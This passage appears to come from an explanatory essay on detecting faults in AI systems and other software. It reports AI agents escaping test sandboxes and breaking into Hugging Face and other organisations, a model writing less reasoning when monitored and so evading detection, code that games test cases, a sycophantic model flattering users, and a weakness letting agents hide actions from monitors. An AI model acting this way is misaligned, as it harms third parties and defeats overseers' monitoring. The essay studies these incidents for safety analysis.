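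Copying also allows fair comparisons, because each model can start from the same point. In OpenAI's replays, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. If the two models were equally likely to misbehave, the chance of a difference this large in Astra's favour would be less than one in 1,000. Neither model received a flag in the most severe category, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. For Astra, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one such flag per 18,000 tasks of the same kind. At a million tasks a day, a rate at that limit would still mean about 55 such flags a day.

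Testers can also examine a model's *activations*, the large sets of numbers it computes while producing each answer. Researchers use a tool called a *sparse autoencoder* to break these down into "features", patterns that often correspond to a recognisable topic or style. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* identifies a "toxic persona" feature that distinguished misaligned models from normal ones. In some cases, this feature revealed that a training procedure would cause misalignment before any of the sampled answers showed it.

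Such features can also affect behaviour directly. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) strengthened individual features in normal models and produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. Adjusting features in misaligned models brought the rate back almost to normal. They then searched a million web documents from the training data for text that activated these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This comes closer to tracing a fault to its cause than testing outputs can, although they were studying a kind of misbehaviour they already knew about.

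Finding an unknown fault this way is harder. In one set of *AuditBench* models, which expressed selective scepticism about AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder revealed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, and the investigator then asked about those subjects. The investigator succeeded in 14 runs with a tool that describes activations in ordinary language, but in 15 with each of two tools that varied the text given to the model without looking inside it.

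Sheshadri and colleagues found that internal tools helped with some models and made little difference or did harm with others. For models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and received the milder training against confession, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. For models with the stricter training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Part of the difficulty was interpreting the evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that recognised the test cases. The autoencoder revealed features about the format of programming competitions, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

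Internal examination may be better at catching a known kind of misbehaviour as it happens. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work in which *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, detected when a model with a planted trigger was misbehaving. Developers could run such a probe while people use the model, so testers would not have to find the trigger first. Developers would still need examples of the same or similar misbehaviour to train the probe.

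For now, OpenAI's monitoring relies heavily on the model's written reasoning, which is becoming less useful. The system card reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain evidence of misbehaviour, and that Astra can do much more without writing any reasoning. In one test, learning that a monitor was reading its reasoning could lead Astra to write less, and it occasionally escaped detection as a result. OpenAI is investigating monitors that read activations instead.

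## How faults in AI systems come to light in use

Developers of language models follow much the same repair cycle as other software companies. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps for updating ChatGPT. OpenAI first tests a new version on large sets of stored questions on subjects such as mathematics, programming and ordinary conversation. Experts who know how the company wants its models to behave then talk to the new version, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Safety tests, which focus on harm by malicious users and on sensitive subjects such as suicide, can block a release. If the version passes, OpenAI gives it to a small number of users in an *A/B test*, which compares how people rate and use the old and new versions, before releasing it to everyone else.

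If a new version of an AI system turns out badly, the company can go back to the old one, usually much faster than it can find the cause of the problem. OpenAI had to go back to an earlier version in April 2025.

### The update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model it then used in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that its answers were aimed too much at pleasing the user. As well as flattering users, it confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

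OpenAI traced the change to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model learns to write answers that score well on several "reward signals". The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favoured agreeable answers.

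The new version did well on the stored questions, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published principles discouraged it and its staff had discussed the risk. Some of the expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the good test results and released the new version.

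A larger A/B test would probably not have changed that decision, because OpenAI was judging the update partly by the kind of feedback that had helped to cause the fault. People who enjoy being flattered do not press the thumbs-down button, just as drivers who pay €2 instead of €50 do not complain.

Staff watched early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday they began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The fault had passed through every earlier stage undetected and came to light within three days of full release. One likely reason is that a rating records only whether someone liked an answer, while a person who complains in words can explain what was wrong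 with it.

OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to block releases over behavioural problems, such as deception or personality issues, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It planned an extra trial stage for volunteers as well. These changes make the same failure less likely to recur. But OpenAI admitted that its tests would never catch everything, partly because the way people use ChatGPT keeps changing. Many were now asking it for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier.

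Restoring the old version did not undo what users had done on the new version's advice. OpenAI gave no estimate of how many users had acted on it.

### Three faults in the machinery around a model

A bad answer may also come from a fault in the ordinary software that runs a model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults, which made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025 without any change to its weights.

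The first fault began on 5 August, when some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8 per cent of that model's requests until 29 August, when engineers made a routine change to how they shared requests among servers. The share then rose, reaching 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30 per cent of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misdirected. Once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, later requests in the conversation were likely to go there too, so some people had repeated trouble while others had none.

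The second fault came from a mistaken setting that engineers introduced on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to words that should almost never appear, so a user who asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the middle of the answer.

The history of the third goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most probable next word sometimes dropped out of consideration and added a workaround. On 26 August 2025 they corrected what they took to be the underlying cause and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in the compiler for Google's chips, which made a shortcut for finding the most probable words sometimes return completely wrong ones. The fault came and went depending on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools, so it was a Heisenbug in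 Gray's sense.

Users started to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. To see why, suppose users complain about 5 per cent of normal answers and 20 per cent of answers to misdirected requests. If 0.8 per cent of requests are misdirected, the share of answers that draw a complaint rises from 5 to 5.12 per cent, which is easy to miss. If 16 per cent are misdirected, it rises to 7.4 per cent. Anthropic opened its investigation in late August, as the complaints became more frequent and persistent.

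Neither Anthropic's tests nor its practice of releasing changes to small groups first had caught the faults. One reason was that Claude often recovers from a single mistake and still reaches a good answer. Another was that the company did not continuously test the live system, where requests were being misrouted. Its privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most conversations unless a user had reported them, so they lacked the examples they needed to reproduce the failures. Because the three faults produced different symptoms on different machines, the reports did not point to any one cause.

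Engineers reversed the second change on 2 September. They corrected the routing fault on 4 September, 30 days after it began, and finished deploying the fix everywhere on 18 September. They also reversed the third change for one model on 4 September, but Anthropic's public notice of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), did not list the older model Opus 3 as affected until 12 September. Engineers never reproduced the compiler fault on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution.

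Anthropic then replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact calculation, developed tests that better distinguish a working installation from a broken one, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the live system. Its engineers could make these changes because they had found a specific cause for each fault, whereas OpenAI had only a probable explanation for GPT-4o's sycophancy.

### Situations that earlier miles had not included

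Waymo's driverless cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about two million a week, according to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). That record provided almost no evidence about a fault introduced in the next month's software.

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. Waymo's cars already had features for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The new predictions sometimes triggered the older features in a car that had stopped for a school bus, as if it were in the way, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. The older features had not caused this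 behaviour before the release.

The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. They updated all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known case. Police and other authorities issued 12 citations for this behaviour, but Waymo reported no collisions.

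The violations continued. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November to reassure it about the updates. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the repair, but this cannot explain the incidents of 12 and 14 January 2026 that the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, is examining. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair worked, because most of the violations had come after it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That is only moderately reassuring, because a violation leads to a citation only if an officer or a camera catches it, and few school buses run in the summer.

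Two other recalls covered software going back to March 2022, so the faults may have been present through four years of driving. One concerned flooded roads. On 20 April 2026 an empty car came to deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it detected the water and slowed down but did not stop. WSOC-TV's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports that the flood swept the car into a creek in San Antonio, where crews recovered it four days later. On the day of the incident, Waymo began keeping its cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding on fast roads. This reduced the failure rate by changing the operational profile, but the fault remained, and Waymo was still working on a permanent repair when it reported the recall in May.

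The second involved motorway roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one car on 11 April and five on 19 April that drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had measures in place to prevent this. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The incidents clustered because every car runs the same software. If one car misreads a closure, others that pass it are likely to misread it too, whereas human drivers make more varied mistakes.

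Waymo updated the cars in June and returned to the motorways. In November California barred Waymo from motorways because of repeated incidents in construction zones, and the company stopped motorway driving nationwide. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo then filed a new recall for driving in closed lanes and had no remedy yet. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events. A second recall for such similar behaviour suggests that the June update covered only some of the situations that cause it.

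None of this contradicts Waymo's low injury rates, since floods, roadworks and stopped school buses make up a small part of ordinary driving.

### When the test does the harm

In 2026 AI models did damage before their release, during tests meant to show whether they were safe. In July OpenAI was measuring how well its *agents*, models that carry out tasks with software tools, could attack computer systems. The agents escaped from the *sandbox*, the isolated environment meant to contain the test, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The *Brief independent investigation* published in August by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack, and that their actions seemed aimed mainly at working out how the test was scored.

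OpenAI's technical report on the incident, also published in August, dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI discovered that its own agents had probably been responsible.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations that it had misconfigured. The Anadolu Agency reported that the evaluations dated back to April, so the mistakes had gone unrecognised for perhaps three months or more. According to EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat*, Anthropic has also said that Claude's unintended actions reached some US government websites, and this led the White House to direct AI companies to secure their systems.

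These incidents show that a test environment is itself a complex system, with its own hidden faults. If a test of the car park program goes wrong, the tester sees a false number. When engineers test an agent's ability to attack computers, they instruct it to do something dangerous and rely on the sandbox to make that harmless, so one wrong setting can turn a simulated attack into a real one. The agents also search for weaknesses as part of the task, which makes them unusually likely to find any that the engineers have overlooked.

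OpenAI concluded that it could not rely on sandboxes alone, and Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes the monitoring the company added. Probes check a model's internal activity for suspicious patterns, other models review its reasoning and actions, and further agents can examine the whole record and decide whether to call a person. When OpenAI replayed the July incident through this system, the first alert came about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face.

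Engineers who already know how an incident unfolded can easily build a monitor that would have caught it, so the replay is fairly weak evidence. A new incident on 20 September was a better test. A model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet, and the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes. A staff member began looking at the alert three minutes later, while the training was still running.

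OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, puts the halt at 11 days and adds that OpenAI has since built a control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Training resumed on 1 October without access to the live internet. Before then, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of the rebuilt environment, and they found previously unknown faults, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying mistake in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version, so users were still exposed.

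### The dispute over gradual release

Developers often defend *iterative deployment*, the policy of releasing models in steps and learning from each release. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI argued that real use helps it spot subtle problems and learn what matters to users. The case supports that claim, since users found in a weekend what the tests had missed. Anthropic likewise credited user reports with helping it isolate its three faults.

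In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that no team of testers can get a model to do everything the public will get it to do after release. He concludes that developers should assume other people will get more out of the model than their own testers did, and set their safety thresholds with a margin for the difference.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects debugging by field use for sufficiently powerful AI systems. *AGI Ruin* (2022) argues that engineers normally learn by failing and trying again, but that nobody would be left to try again after a failure by an AI capable of killing everyone. Developers would have to succeed on what he called the "first critical try". They could practise on weaker systems, but he expected some methods that worked on those to fail on a system powerful enough to be dangerous.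 Parnas had made a similar objection to missile-defence software.

A limited trial can miss a rare fault that causes many failures after full release. Suppose people give a model 100 million tasks a day, and a fault causes a failure in one task in ten million. A trial with 1 per cent of users produces one failure every ten days on average, so a week's trial has about an even chance of producing none. After full release there are ten failures a day. If the developer takes five days to notice the fault and withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, there will be about 50 failures. If it takes 30 days, as Anthropic did to correct its routing, there will be about 300.

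Finding a fault through use is acceptable if it results in fifty strange answers, but not if it results in fifty deaths. A method that starts by waiting for a failure is useless when a single failure could cause a catastrophe. The worst single failure therefore matters more than the average one, and its severity depends partly on what a model can reach. GPT-4o could harm people only through what it wrote to them, whereas the agents in the July test could act directly on other people's computers.

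Whether an alert comes early enough depends on how fast the harm happens. An alert after 30 minutes would have been early enough in July, because the agents took more than 30 hours to get from the sandbox to Hugging Face. It would be too late for an attack that took ten minutes. Developers can measure detection times only for incidents that somebody detects. In October 2026 METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

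How far a fault can be undone depends on how the model was released as well as on the harm. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it within a day. If the company publishes the weights, other people keep their copies and can decline any later fix. Even a withdrawn model may leave lasting effects, such as stolen data or decisions made on its advice.

The developers' case is strongest if serious failures are preceded by milder ones with the same cause. The Hugging Face attack did real harm, but OpenAI could stop the agents and learn from it, and by September it was detecting an escape in minutes instead of days. Yudkowsky's argument applies to systems that would give no such warning, for example because a model recognised tests and behaved well until it could no longer be stopped. The incidents of 2026 cannot settle whether future models will be like that, since all were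 caught and contained. They do show that holding back a release is not enough, because both companies' models reached real targets from inside a test.

Gradual release is a sensible way to find faults in an update to a chatbot on the developer's own servers, as long as somebody is looking for the right ones. The case for it is much weaker for agents with wide access to other people's systems, because nobody has yet established how much harm one could do before anyone noticed.

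### Arguments before training

If the first failure may be the harmful one, developers need reasons for confidence before they start. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that other safety-critical industries have historically used safety cases for this. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed using them for the most capable AI models, and said that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. It defined development to include training.

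OpenAI moved towards this position after the summer's incidents. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The company's first guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody has seen before.

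A safety case for training is hard to write because the model changes with every adjustment to its weights. The engineers who verified seL4 knew exactly which program their proof described, but evidence about last week's version of a model in training may not hold for this week's. The safety case therefore has to rest mainly on what surrounds the model, such as the sandbox, the monitoring and the people who respond to alerts.

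OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) follows that approach. The company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before public release. It relies most on isolation and monitoring during research, when it is least sure of a model's behaviour. It also says it held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI expects that if one layer of protection fails, the others will limit the harm. That depends on the layers failing independently, as with the two channels of a reactor's shut-down system. An agent that could leave its sandbox and hide its actions from the monitor would defeat two layers at once.

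Much of the evidence in a safety case will come from evaluations. In *What AI Evaluations for Preventing Catastrophic Risks Can and Cannot Do* (2024), Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that evaluations can establish a lower limit on a model's abilities but not an upper one. A model that completes a dangerous task in a test has at least that much ability, but one that fails might still succeed with a better prompt, better tools or more attempts. They also argued that evaluations cannot reliably forecast what later models will be able to do, or establish that a model acting on its own is safe. A safety case that relies on a model's inability to do something, or on its good behaviour in tests, therefore needs other support.

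The company that writes a safety case has a commercial interest in its conclusion. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review the company's decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies also embed outside evaluators. Anthropic committed to this, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it.

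In a pilot review, the outside groups METR and Redwood found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden agents' actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times.
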